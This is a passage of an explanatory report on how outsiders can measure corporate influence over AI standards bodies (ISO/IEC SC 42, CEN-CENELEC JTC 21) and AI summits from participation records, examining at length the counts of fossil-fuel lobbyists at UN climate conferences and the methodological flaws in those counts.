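# Measuring corporate influence over AI standards and AI summits from participation records

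## How AI standards and summit outcomes are made, and what records they leave

A technical standard is a document in which specialists set out an agreed way of making, describing or testing something. Standards define paper sizes and the crash tests for child car seats, for example. Most are voluntary, but they gain force when a law, a contract or a buyer refers to them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places broad duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards. AI summits are newer and less formal. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and ministers, officials and company executives have since met roughly once a year to agree joint statements about the technology.

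Companies take part in both AI standards-setting and AI summits. Outsiders can seldom watch the work, so they use participation records to judge how far companies shape the results. These are any documents that tie named people or organisations to a process, such as attendance lists, committee rosters, author lines and minutes. Campaigners have long counted fossil-fuel lobbyists' badges at UN climate conferences, and scholars have counted authors and chairs at the bodies that write internet and telephone standards. How well these methods work for AI depends on each venue's procedure, which determines what records exist and who may read them.

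Article 10 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their training data and reduce it, using practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose. Standards bodies will have to decide which practices are appropriate. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the Act thereby "outsources many of its difficult normative questions" to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

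### Presence, activity, influence

In an invented example, a committee is writing a standard for testing AI software, and its draft requires makers to repeat the tests after every update. An engineer from a software firm has a seat on the committee. Her name on the committee's list is *presence*, which shows only that she could attend. She then proposes replacing "after every update" with "once a year" and defends the change at two meetings. Her proposal and her defense of it are *activity*, meaning things a participant does on the record.

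Suppose the committee publishes the standard with "once a year" in it. The firm's *influence* is the difference between this outcome and the one the committee would have reached without the firm. If most of the other members would have come to the same view by themselves, the firm had no influence, however active it was. A firm with no representative on the committee still has influence if the members soften a clause because they expect that firm to ignore a strict one.

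*Agenda influence* is influence over which questions a committee takes up. For example, the firm may have helped persuade the committee, years earlier, to write a standard on testing but none on compensating people harmed by the software. There would then be no drafts, comments or votes on compensation to count.

Of these, presence is the easiest to document and influence is the hardest, because measuring influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

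### An international standard: SC 42

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), created in 2017. It is part of JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, two Geneva-based organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The American standards body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as the committee's chair until the end of 2027. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

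Only countries vote in SC 42, and each has one vote. Companies cannot join, but their employees can take part through a national standards body, usually by joining its mirror committee, which decides the country's position and names its experts. Luxembourg's mirror committee has 28 delegates, who have access to both SC 42 and its European counterpart.

A new standard starts as a proposal. National bodies vote on whether to take it up, and enough of them must also promise to supply experts. A proposal that fails at this stage never becomes a draft, so this vote is the main opportunity to influence the agenda. An approved project then goes to a working group. According to ISO's (2026) summary of that year's rule changes, every project must now belong to one.

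Individual experts draft the standards. Under ISO and IEC rules, they speak for themselves and not for the country that named them, although an employer generally pays for their time. The convenor and the project editor have more say over the text than the rest of the group, though neither has an extra vote. The convenor chairs the meetings and judges when the group has reached consensus, which the rules define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. Consensus does not require unanimity, so the convenor must decide whether an objection is serious enough to hold up the work. The project editor maintains the text, enters the agreed changes and often suggests wording to settle disputes.

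When the group is satisfied, the draft goes to the national bodies, which comment on a standard form that identifies each comment by country. If a company wants a change and its mirror committee accepts it, the change therefore arrives as a comment from Germany or Japan, with no trace of the company. After one or more rounds of comments, the national bodies vote on the Draft International Standard. Under the long-standing rule, two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. ISO and IEC then publish the standard, sometimes after a further ballot on the final text. The published standard names the committee that prepared it but no authors.

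Standards work can be slow. ISO/IEC 24970, an SC 42 project, covers logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), edited by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), ISO registered the draft on 17 September 2025 and planned to open a three-month ballot on 18 November, after translation. The Luxembourg sheet still listed the project as unfinished in July 2026.

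ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) gives 5 October 2026 as the date when a single edition of the ISO and IEC procedures replaced the separate supplement that JTC 1 and its subcommittees had followed. Anyone comparing SC 42 projects across that date should check which rules applied.

### A European standard: JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are also national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Its working groups run much like those of SC 42, with mirror committees naming the experts, but the process starts and ends differently because the resulting standards can acquire legal force.

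The process starts when the European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request listing the subjects on which it wants standards. The Commission made its request for the AI Act in 2023 and amended it in 2025. Whoever shapes that list has agenda influence over everything that follows. CEN and CENELEC have since narrowed the agenda further. ETUC reports that on 30 September 2025 their Technical Board postponed the registration of any new project not directly linked to the request, even where the board accepted that there was market demand for it. The pause lasts until JTC 21 has dealt with the public comments on the requested standards.

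The next stage is drafting, and some of it happens outside JTC 21. Some projects run in parallel with SC 42, the international committee, which leads them. These include the ISO logging standard and a standard for evaluating language software. A company that cares about those texts has good reason to send its people to SC 42, and a count of JTC 21 members would miss them. SC 42 standards do not always suit EU law, though. In its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the European Commission said it had found ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management because the two texts rested on different ideas of risk.

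Commission officials sit in on JTC 21's work. Seven had registered as observers at the time of the reply. They have no vote and, by the Commission's account, take no part in the drafting, but they explain what the Act requires and warn of problems that would cause a draft to fail later. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed every existing draft and found faults, including in how detailed the requirements were. Under the definitions above, this work counts as activity and possibly as considerable influence, but a roster would show these officials only as observers.

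When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies put it out to public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has told national authorities that anyone with an interest may comment through the national body. The national bodies then vote, and the votes of larger countries count for more. Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's regulation on standardisation, only these national bodies may make decisions on standards that the Commission has requested, so companies and other non-members cannot vote on them.

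The Commission next checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only at that point. A company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat its product as meeting the duties in the Act that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A company may choose another route, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself. For most firms the standard will be the obvious choice, so they have good reason to try to influence its wording. National governments and the European Parliament can still object after the reference is published.

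One AI standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets out a quality management system, the documented procedures that a company providing AI systems uses to keep its own work in order. Working Group 2 of JTC 21 agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

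JTC 21 has not always followed the full sequence since October 2025. Because the drafts were badly late, the Technical Board allowed standards to skip the formal vote, the last before publication, if they had passed the enquiry vote. It also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Some working group experts objected, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to meet their concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the step as exceptional and temporary.

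Both shortcuts weaken the link between participation records and influence. Skipping the formal vote leaves enquiry comments until the next version of the standard, so a trade union or a company could file fifty comments without changing the text that companies will first rely on. When a handful of people finish a draft, the working group's membership list becomes a poor guide to who wrote it.

### The four organisations without a vote

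EU law tries to offset the weight of industry by supporting four organisations that represent groups with less money and time: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups, and ETUC for workers. People in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after the annex to the standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them. The AI Act's Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, is unrelated. The four organisations may send experts and join discussions, but only the national bodies vote.

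The Commission's reply indicates that the four organisations take part unevenly. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and is active in several others. ECOS seems mostly to monitor the work. Small Business Standards convenes Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286 and is now working on risk management, but a tally of votes would miss this role because the organisation has no vote.

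The unevenness is partly due to money. The Commission pays ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 for work across all standardisation, of which AI is a small part. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million through a different kind of grant. The Commission concedes that even with this support, the organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process, and more so at international level. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's plenary in Sydney in October 2025, so they pieced together their account from the meeting papers.

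The achievements of the four are harder to establish. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, but this does not show whether the text would have been different without them.

### The European timetable at the end of 2026

EN 18286 is so far the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It points companies instead to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

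Most of the other texts were at the enquiry stage or earlier when 2026 began. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity and logging went out for enquiry in May. Catalogue entries from the standards seller iTeh Standards list forecast dates of January 2027 for cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and the end of May 2027 for logging (*prEN 18229-1*). These dates have slipped before and may slip again.

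The missing standards were one reason why the EU postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard keeps to its forecast and the Commission takes as long with it, the standard will have legal effect roughly three months before the first of those dates.

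The system may also change. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to speed up European standardisation and give smaller companies a larger role in it.

### Climate conferences and AI summits

A climate COP is the yearly Conference of the Parties to the UN's 1992 climate treaty. The parties are 197 states and the European Union. They decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule. Delegates negotiate texts line by line over two weeks, in open plenaries and in smaller meetings that may be closed. A permanent secretariat in Bonn handles documents and registration.

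Everyone who enters the official venue needs a badge, which requires a nomination. Governments can nominate anyone to their delegations, including company staff. Other organisations, such as UN agencies, charities and trade associations, can apply for observer status and then nominate their own people. Observers may attend open meetings and make statements, but they do not negotiate. The secretariat publishes a list of participants and the party or organisation that nominated each of them, and since 2023 the registration form has also asked for an affiliation. Counts of lobbyists are based on this list. A company employee can be listed under a government, a trade association or the company itself, so the nominator alone does not identify an employer.

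AI summits have no comparable procedures. A government offers to host, chooses the theme and decides whom to invite. Officials settle most of the declaration before the leaders arrive. The declaration is voluntary, and each government decides whether to sign. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris in February 2025. Companies sometimes sign their own texts, as sixteen did with a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Another government then hosts the next summit, as India's did in February 2026. No standing secretariat keeps a register from one summit to the next, so each host decides what to publish and in what form.

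### Which records an outsider can get

Most of the useful papers from the two standards committees require a login, including SC 42's working documents. Some SC 42 papers are public elsewhere. Its business plan is on JTC 1's website, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) is on the Indian standards body's site. The 34 resolutions passed unanimously unless marked otherwise. They record the committee's decisions but not who argued for what.

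JTC 21 is stricter about confidentiality. CEN and CENELEC rules keep working documents within the cooperating bodies, and the code of conduct commits experts to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent. Participants share the minutes and the list of members among themselves. The list on the online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not their employer. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official figures on the matter either.

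The Commission defends this on legal grounds, arguing that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the public's right of access to the law starts then. By that reasoning, the public has had a right to the text of EN 18286 since October 2026, but not to the minutes, proposals and earlier drafts that would show how it was written. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration in November 2026, though she suggested more openness.

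Membership lists of national committees can show which employers are behind a country's position. British standards, for example, carry a note that readers can request a list of the organisations on the responsible committee. The list doesn't show which of those organisations sent someone to the international meeting.

The marks in the table show which records someone can find without an account or a seat. "Partly public" covers records that are incomplete, that only some countries or hosts release, or that name organisations but not people.

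| Venue | Attendance | Affiliation | Draft authorship | Chairs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Closed | Partly public (some national committees) | Closed | Partly public (committee chair named) | Partly public (some resolutions) |
| JTC 21 | Closed | Partly public (some national committees) | Closed | Partly public (some convenorships known) | Closed |
| Climate COPs | Public | Partly public (participants describe themselves) | Partly public (governments' written submissions) | Public | Partly public (official reports; closed meetings left out) |
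| AI summits | Partly public (varies by host) | Partly public (often organisations only) | Closed | Partly public (host and some session chairs) | Partly public (summaries by the host) |

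## Counting industry badges at climate conferences

Since 2021, campaigners have counted the fossil fuel lobbyists at climate COPs from the public participant lists. Their count is probably the best-known attempt to measure corporate presence from a participation record.

Most of the counts come from Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants to keep polluting companies out of the talks. Researchers from member groups such as Global Witness and Corporate Europe Observatory classify the delegates. The coalition's aim gives it an interest in a high count, but it publishes its classification rules and gives an anonymised list to anyone who asks, so outsiders can check its decisions.

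### From the UN's list to a number

The count starts with the provisional list of participants that the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) posts as each conference opens. For COP30, in Belém, Brazil, it posted the list on 10 November 2025.

Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) then has to connect each person on the list to an organisation, and the organisation to the fossil fuel industry. According to *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025), it connects people to organisations using only the UN's list, through either the delegation whose badge they hold or any other affiliation they declared. An oil executive who registers as a ministry's guest and declares no company is therefore not counted, however well known they are.

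To classify the organisations, KBPO also consults company websites, lobbying registers, press reports and data from InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks how companies lobby on climate policy. Its method has varied from year to year. For COP28 in Dubai, a script compared the UN's list with three lists of likely attendees the team had already drawn up, and people then reviewed every line, according to Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*. For COP29 in Baku, the team searched the web for each organisation and passed the results to a language model, which classified the organisation and gave reasons and references. Investigators checked every classification by hand, according to Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29*. The method note in Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil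 fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025) mentions only manual classification, a script that flagged matches from earlier years, and a round of fact-checking.

KBPO defines a fossil fuel lobbyist as a delegate who "can be reasonably assumed to have the objective of influencing" policy or law in the interests of the fossil fuel industry or a company in it. KBPO holds that anyone who applies to attend a COP is trying to influence the debate, so it counts any delegate who works for a relevant company or has a badge from a relevant association. It accepts that it cannot know what a given person does at the conference, so the count measures only presence.

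### Which organisations qualify

A company qualifies as a fossil fuel company if it has significant business in exploring for, extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them, even if this is not its main business. For example, Global Witness's COP28 release names EDF, a French utility best known for its nuclear plants, among the "fossil fuel giants" on France's delegation.

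A trade association or similar body qualifies if fossil fuel companies have a significant place on its board or among its members, if it publicly states that it represents the industry, or if it has a recent record of lobbying for the industry's positions. Everyone on a qualifying body's badge then counts. The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), a carbon-markets group whose members include ExxonMobil, Chevron and BP, brought 60 people to COP30. An ExxonMobil employee and someone from a solar firm would each count once if they attended on IETA badges. KBPO acknowledges that some groups have ended up in fossil fuel delegations this way, but responds that they chose to accept the badge.

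The rule on associations has a large effect on the total. The ten largest associations on KBPO's COP30 list account for 483 of its 1,602 lobbyists, or 30%. The International Chamber of Commerce has the most, with 148. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) gives the same number for the chamber's whole delegation, so KBPO counted every delegate, although the chamber represents business of all kinds. The list also includes 60 people from Abeeólica, Brazil's wind power association, which presumably qualified through its members.

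It is less clear how banks and consultancies are counted. KBPO's rules exclude firms whose clients come from a range of sectors, unless the overwhelming majority of their work is for fossil fuel companies. But a version of the COP30 press release, allAfrica's *Fossil Fuel Lobbyists Flood COP30 Climate Talks in Brazil* (2025), has an extra line stating that the team counted delegates from institutions that have provided significant finance to fossil fuel companies since the Paris Agreement. Global Witness's releases for the two previous conferences stated that the analysis excluded finance. If the extra line is right, the COP30 number covers a wider group than the COP29 number, and nobody has published how much wider.

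KBPO describes its figures as conservative, which is fair in that the method cannot catch delegates who hide an oil company affiliation. But the method probably also counts people from large general business associations who have little stake in oil, gas or coal, so the total could be too high or too low.

### Company staff inside government delegations

Governments can give party badges to members of their official delegation and "party overflow" badges to extra people they want to bring. According to Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust*, some countries issue overflow badges without limit, and Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil had among the most at COP29. Overflow delegates cannot speak for the country, but they can enter private negotiating spaces and government-only areas, as Sabido (2026) points out in *EU brings fewer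 fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure*.

KBPO's rules don't treat a government as a fossil fuel organisation, so it counts delegates on government or overflow badges as lobbyists only if they declare a qualifying affiliation. At COP30 it found about 599 lobbyists on overflow badges and 164 on what it calls government badges. If the two groups do not overlap, they total 763 people, nearly half of all the lobbyists it counted. This part of the count therefore depends on delegates having declared their affiliations candidly.

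Some of the people on KBPO's list work for state-owned companies. Norway's delegation in Belém included six senior executives of Equinor, its state-controlled oil and gas company, and AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025) notes that the list also includes state-owned firms from Africa, Brazil, China and the Gulf. KBPO treats their staff like those of any other company. The argument for this is that Equinor profits from selling oil and gas whoever owns its shares. The argument against it is that a government that sends its own oil company's executives may simply be choosing its advisers, and may already have held the policy it defends. Badge records don't show whether the company influenced the government or the government directed the company.

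### The counts and the disclosure rule

Campaigners counted 503 fossil fuel lobbyists at COP26 in Glasgow, 636 at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, 2,456 at COP28, 1,773 at COP29 and 1,602 at COP30. The table's totals for COP26 and COP27 come from McSweeney (2022), *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?*, and those for COP28 and COP29 come from Global Witness. The COP30 total is the sum of the categories in UNFCCC's provisional table.

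| Conference | Lobbyists counted | Participants | Lobbyists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | almost 40,000 | about 1.3% |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | more than 33,000 | about 1.9% |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | 97,372 | 2.5% |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | 52,305 | 3.4% |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 | 42,170 | 3.8% |

The totals behind these shares are not all of the same kind, so the apparently steady rise may be misleading. The COP28 total is far above the roughly 80,000 people who attended, and it probably includes support staff, whom the named lists leave out. If so, the share at COP28 was higher than 2.5%, perhaps by enough to remove much of the apparent rise between COP28 and COP29.

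The larger break comes between COP27 and COP28, when the 2023 disclosure rule took effect. Before that, delegates could leave out their affiliation. Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists attend UN climate talks more than 7000 times* reports that TotalEnergies' chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, attended COP27 in a German NGO's delegation, and that Bernard Looney, then head of BP, was part of Mauritania's. The UN also used to leave thousands of overflow delegates off its lists, as Carbon Brief explains, but the recent spreadsheets name them.

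The count nearly quadrupled in a year when the conference roughly tripled in size and the list became more revealing. More lobbyists may also have come. Global Witness itself says that the new rule exposed many who would probably have attended earlier conferences unnoticed. No published figure separates these effects. Someone with the underlying lists could partly separate them by recounting every year using only the nominating delegation and ignoring declared affiliations, because that test works on both old and new lists. The recount would miss most company staff on government badges, but it would do so consistently across years.

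People often ignore the rule change when comparing counts. Downie (2025), in *Brazil is trying to stop fossil fuel interests derailing COP30*, describes estimates as having risen sharply, from 503 in Glasgow before the change to 1,773 in Baku after it. Others treat the count as a measure of influence. In 2022, before the rule, Global Witness' *More fossil fuel lobbyists than representatives of the ten nations most impacted* (2022) described the increase of a quarter from COP26 to COP27 as "showing a rise in the influence of the fossil fuel industry". The extra 133 badges could not show that, even if each one represented a new lobbyist. Finding out whether more badges lead to weaker decisions requires data on the decisions.

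### Longer records of attendance

Researchers studying attendance before 2021 have to build a dataset from the UN's final participant lists, which are mostly PDFs in varying formats. Carbon Brief has compiled official totals for every COP since the first, in Berlin in 1995, along with the size and gender balance of each country's delegation. These data are useful for denominators and for comparing countries, but delegates aren't classified by industry.

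KBPO has its own long series, covering COP9 in 2003 to COP27 in 2022. It searched the delegate lists for a fixed set of names instead of classifying every delegate. The set included the 100 largest oil and gas producers since 2000, the largest historical emitters and the industry's main trade associations, along with their former names and subsidiaries. The search found at least 7,200 passes. Using a fixed set of names should make this series more consistent over time than the yearly head counts, though it depends just as much on what people chose to declare. It also depends heavily on whether IETA, a carbon-trading association, counts as a fossil fuel lobby, because IETA alone accounts for 2,769 of the passes, or 38%.

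Both series count passes. Scoop's *Fossil Fuel Companies Attending Recent U.N. Climate Talks* gives KBPO's total for COP26 to COP29 as at least 5,368 lobbyists from 859 organisations. That total is the sum of the four yearly counts, so a lobbyist who went to all four conferences appears in it four times.

### How the share rose while the count fell

KBPO announced that lobbyists' share of attendance at COP30 was the largest on record, "a 12% increase" on their share at Baku. The number of lobbyists fell by just under 10%, from 1,773 to 1,602. Both statements can be true if total attendance fell by a larger percentage.

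The total equals the count divided by the share. The count fell to 0.904 of its earlier value and the share rose to 1.12 times its earlier value, so the total must have fallen to 0.904 / 1.12 = 0.807 of its earlier value, a drop of about 19%.

KBPO does not state which attendance total it used to calculate the lobbyists' share at COP30. Carbon Brief reported 56,118 people registered to attend in person, TerraDaily carried a UN figure of about 44,000 accredited, and the UN's provisional table of named participants adds up to 42,170. Only the last total fits the 12% rise in share that KBPO reported. It is 19% below the 52,305 that Global Witness gave for COP29, and it gives a share of 3.80%, up from 3.39%. With the 56,118 figure, the share would have fallen to 2.9%. KBPO was right to prefer the smaller total, because its lobbyists come from the named lists and the larger figure probably includes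 support staff who do not appear there.

"One in every 25" rounds the share up slightly, since 42,170 divided by 1,602 is just over 26. The share rose by about 0.4 percentage points from Baku.

Governments accounted for about 95% of the fall in the overall total. The provisional table in UNFCCC (2024) shows 33,158 people on party and overflow badges at COP29. A year later there were 23,509, a drop of 9,649. Belém was remote and short of hotel rooms, and many governments sent fewer people. The lobbyists' share would therefore have risen even if industry had sent the same number of people.

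Industry did act differently, though, or at least the mix of lobbyists changed. The ten largest trade associations supplied 168 lobbyists at COP29 and 483 at COP30. Four of the ten at COP30 were Brazilian, with 206 people between them, as one might expect with Brazil hosting. The International Chamber of Commerce went from at most ten people on KBPO's COP29 list to 148 at COP30. If KBPO had left the chamber out at COP30, the count would have been 1,454 and the share 3.45%, only about 2% above the COP29 share. That is the most the choice could change the figures, because some of the chamber's delegates may work for oil companies and would have counted anyway. A record that depends on how one general business group is classified is weak evidence of a trend.

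All of these figures are for people who registered, and many never came. The final list, in UNFCCC (2025), has 16,506 people on party and overflow badges, 30% fewer than the provisional list a month earlier. KBPO's phrase "granted access" is accurate, but the provisional list cannot establish Downie's statement that around 1,600 lobbyists "arrived". KBPO publishes during the conference because that is when journalists are interested. A second count from the final list, made after the secretariat has checked who collected a badge, would show how many of the 1,602 were there.

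### Delegates who do not say whom they work for

Disclosure has remained incomplete since 2023. According to Transparency International's *Transparency concerns at COP30*, 54% of participants in national delegations either gave no type of affiliation or picked a vague one such as "Guest" or "Other". Russia, Tanzania, South Africa and Mexico disclosed no affiliation for any delegate with a party badge.

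The 54% applies only to national delegations. It could represent about 6,200 people or about 12,700, depending on whether the anti-corruption group included overflow badges. Transparency International Australia's *Open letter to Minister Bowen* (2026) later misreported it as more than half of "all delegates". The figure is also not comparable with the organisation's COP29 finding that nearly one in six participants of every kind failed to give details. It may overstate the gap that matters for KBPO, since people who ticked "Guest" as their type of affiliation could still have named an employer in another field of the registration form.

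Even so, the gap makes comparisons between countries unreliable. KBPO reported 33 fossil fuel lobbyists on Japan's delegation in Belém, 22 on France's and 17 on Norway's, all countries whose delegates declared where they worked. At COP27, according to Quartz's *COP27 is flooded by hundreds of fossil fuel lobbyists*, Global Witness found that one in five members of Russia's delegation were lobbyists for Gazprom and other Russian energy interests. KBPO would have had no way to identify a Gazprom employee who held a Russian party badge in Belém. Ranking delegations by these counts therefore favours the governments that disclose least.

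For COP30 the UN secretariat added questions about who had paid for a participant's attendance and whether the person's aims matched those of the climate treaties. Transparency International criticised the questions as voluntary and directed mainly at observers, and they do not apply to people on government badges. Carbon Brief found that 11% of the 11,300 registered NGO observers declined to disclose their funding, while others gave entries such as "oil & gas", "law" and "aquarium". On alignment with the treaties, 9,755 answered yes and the remaining 1,545 left the field blank, so the question did little to distinguish participants. The employer field has been much more useful, and an AI summit host could easily add one to its registration form.

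### European Union delegations

Fossil Free Politics, a campaign in the KBPO coalition, has used the coalition's data to look at the EU. In *EU governments at COP31*, Sabido (2026) counts 332 fossil fuel lobbyists on the delegations of member states and the European Commission: 132 at COP28, 116 at COP29 and 84 at COP30. Fifteen member states brought 327 of them, and the Commission brought the other five, all to COP28.

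Sabido credits the decline partly to the campaign's own pressure, but the data give little support for that. The number of EU governments' lobbyists fell by 36% between COP28 and COP30, while KBPO's worldwide count fell by 35%. The EU's share of the count was 5.4% in Dubai, 6.5% in Baku and 5.2% in Belém, as one would expect if EU governments had followed the general trend. The Commission's record supports the campaigners better, since it went from five lobbyists to none and stayed there for three years, though it has refused to commit to the policy.

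For COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, Sabido reports that Italy brought 50 lobbyists, up from 12 in Belém; France brought 17, down from 22; and Belgium brought five. All came on overflow badges. The headline of the analysis is that the EU brought fewer lobbyists than the year before, but it gives no EU-wide total. Those three countries brought 72, so the EU total could have fallen below the previous year's 84 only if all the other member states together brought fewer than 12.

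### COP31 and the change of method

KBPO's own analysis of COP31 took a different form. On 13 November 2026, Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) gave a count of organisations instead of a head count of fossil fuel lobbyists. The coalition went through the provisional list and selected 103 companies and industry associations that InfluenceMap's scores mark as obstructing climate policy or clearly out of line with it. Sixty are fossil fuel groups. The others are banks, farming and food companies, cross-sector associations and three technology groups, one of them Amazon with 12 people. (The categories add up to 105, perhaps because two organisations fall into more than one.)

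The scores rate what an organisation does in public. According to InfluenceMap's *FAQ*, they cover its comments on policy and its dealings with policymakers, from social media and sponsored research to meetings with regulators and campaign funding. They leave out internal strategy.

The weakest part of KBPO's old method was that it assumed a delegate's objective from the employer's line of business. The filter instead uses evidence of how the employer has behaved, so a wind power association would no longer count merely because an oil company had joined it. The filter also covers companies outside the energy sector that lobby against climate rules. KBPO had never counted these, although other groups have counted some of them. DeSmog's *More Than 300 Lobbyists for Industrial Agriculture Attend COP30* covers farming, and The Good Lobby's *Record high number of fossil fuel lobbyists at COP30*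 (2025) cites a separate count of 531 lobbyists for carbon capture. Adding such counts together would count some people twice, such as an oil company employee promoting carbon capture.

Companies that attend climate conferences differ in their positions on climate policy. Transparency International's earlier *Climate Summit or Industry Trade Fair?* examined 466 companies and associations that had attended COP28 or COP29 and were in InfluenceMap's database. Of these, 41% held positions that did not support energy transition policies, and 27% clearly supported them. The old method would have counted a fossil fuel company in either group as a lobbyist, regardless of its position.

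Using InfluenceMap's scores also has drawbacks. An organisation can appear among the 103 only if InfluenceMap has scored it, which favours large companies that lobby openly. One that works quietly through a ministry may have a good score or none. The count also depends on how bad a score must be for an organisation to be included, which someone has to decide. And the scores measure lobbying on national and regional policy, so they are weak evidence of what a company's people did in Antalya. KBPO nevertheless introduced the results as revealing "the notable presence – and more importantly influence" of the polluters, although it had shown only that they were present and had a record of lobbying elsewhere.

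The change ends the series at COP30. The new figure counts organisations, covers more industries and drops any fossil fuel company without a poor score. KBPO reported how the groups' people got in: 222 on overflow badges, 203 through NGOs, 45 as guests of the host and 31 on official delegations. Comparing that total of 501 with the previous year's 1,602 would suggest a collapse in lobbying that nobody has observed. KBPO could make the years comparable by applying the InfluenceMap filter to its lists for COP28, COP29 and COP30.

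Comparisons with small countries continued after the method changed. KBPO calculated that the delegations of the 103 groups outnumbered that of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to 1, and *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (Anderson, 2026) repeated the ratio. Since the groups sent about 500 people, the ratio implies that the country sent about five, up from two the year before. Such ratios are a fair measure of how few people poor countries can send to a two-week negotiation, but they would still be lopsided if half the companies had stayed home.

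### Why companies attend

For *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists*, The Independent asked the UN secretariat about the number of lobbyists counted at COP30. A spokesperson pointed to the transparency measures in place since 2023 and said that national governments have "sole authority to decide who is in their delegations". The secretariat can therefore ask delegates for information, but it cannot turn away an oil executive whom France has nominated. Brazil's presidency replied that the ecological transition "requires everyone's involvement", including that of business. Its COP president had earlier called on all business leaders to come to Belém.

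At an industry trade show in Cairo in February 2022, executives from ExxonMobil and other oil producers complained that organisers had largely excluded them from COP26, according to Quartz. Campaigners had counted 503 fossil fuel lobbyists there. Both accounts can be true, since a badge admits someone to the conference but doesn't guarantee a speaking slot or a meeting, and the industry no longer had the showy pavilions it once did.

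Some industry attendees go to do business. Sabido writes that lobbyists whom EU governments had brought to COP29 signed gas deals there. This is damaging to those governments, but it also undercuts KBPO's premise that everyone who applies to attend is there to shape policy. Other companies have been open about wanting influence, and Global Witness notes that Shell has boasted of affecting the outcome of the 2015 Paris conference. The UN's list doesn't show which attendees came to make deals and which came to lobby.

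Christiana Figueres, who headed the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and had long favoured including the fossil fuel industry, said in 2023 that its companies should not be at the talks if they came only to obstruct. The participant list cannot be used to apply that test because it does not record conduct. In June 2026 the secretariat held a public dialogue in Bonn on transparency and conflicts of interest, which its head, Simon Stiell, opened. Several governments supported stronger safeguards, but the talks still had no conflict-of-interest policy when COP31 opened that November.

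## Counting who sits on standards committees

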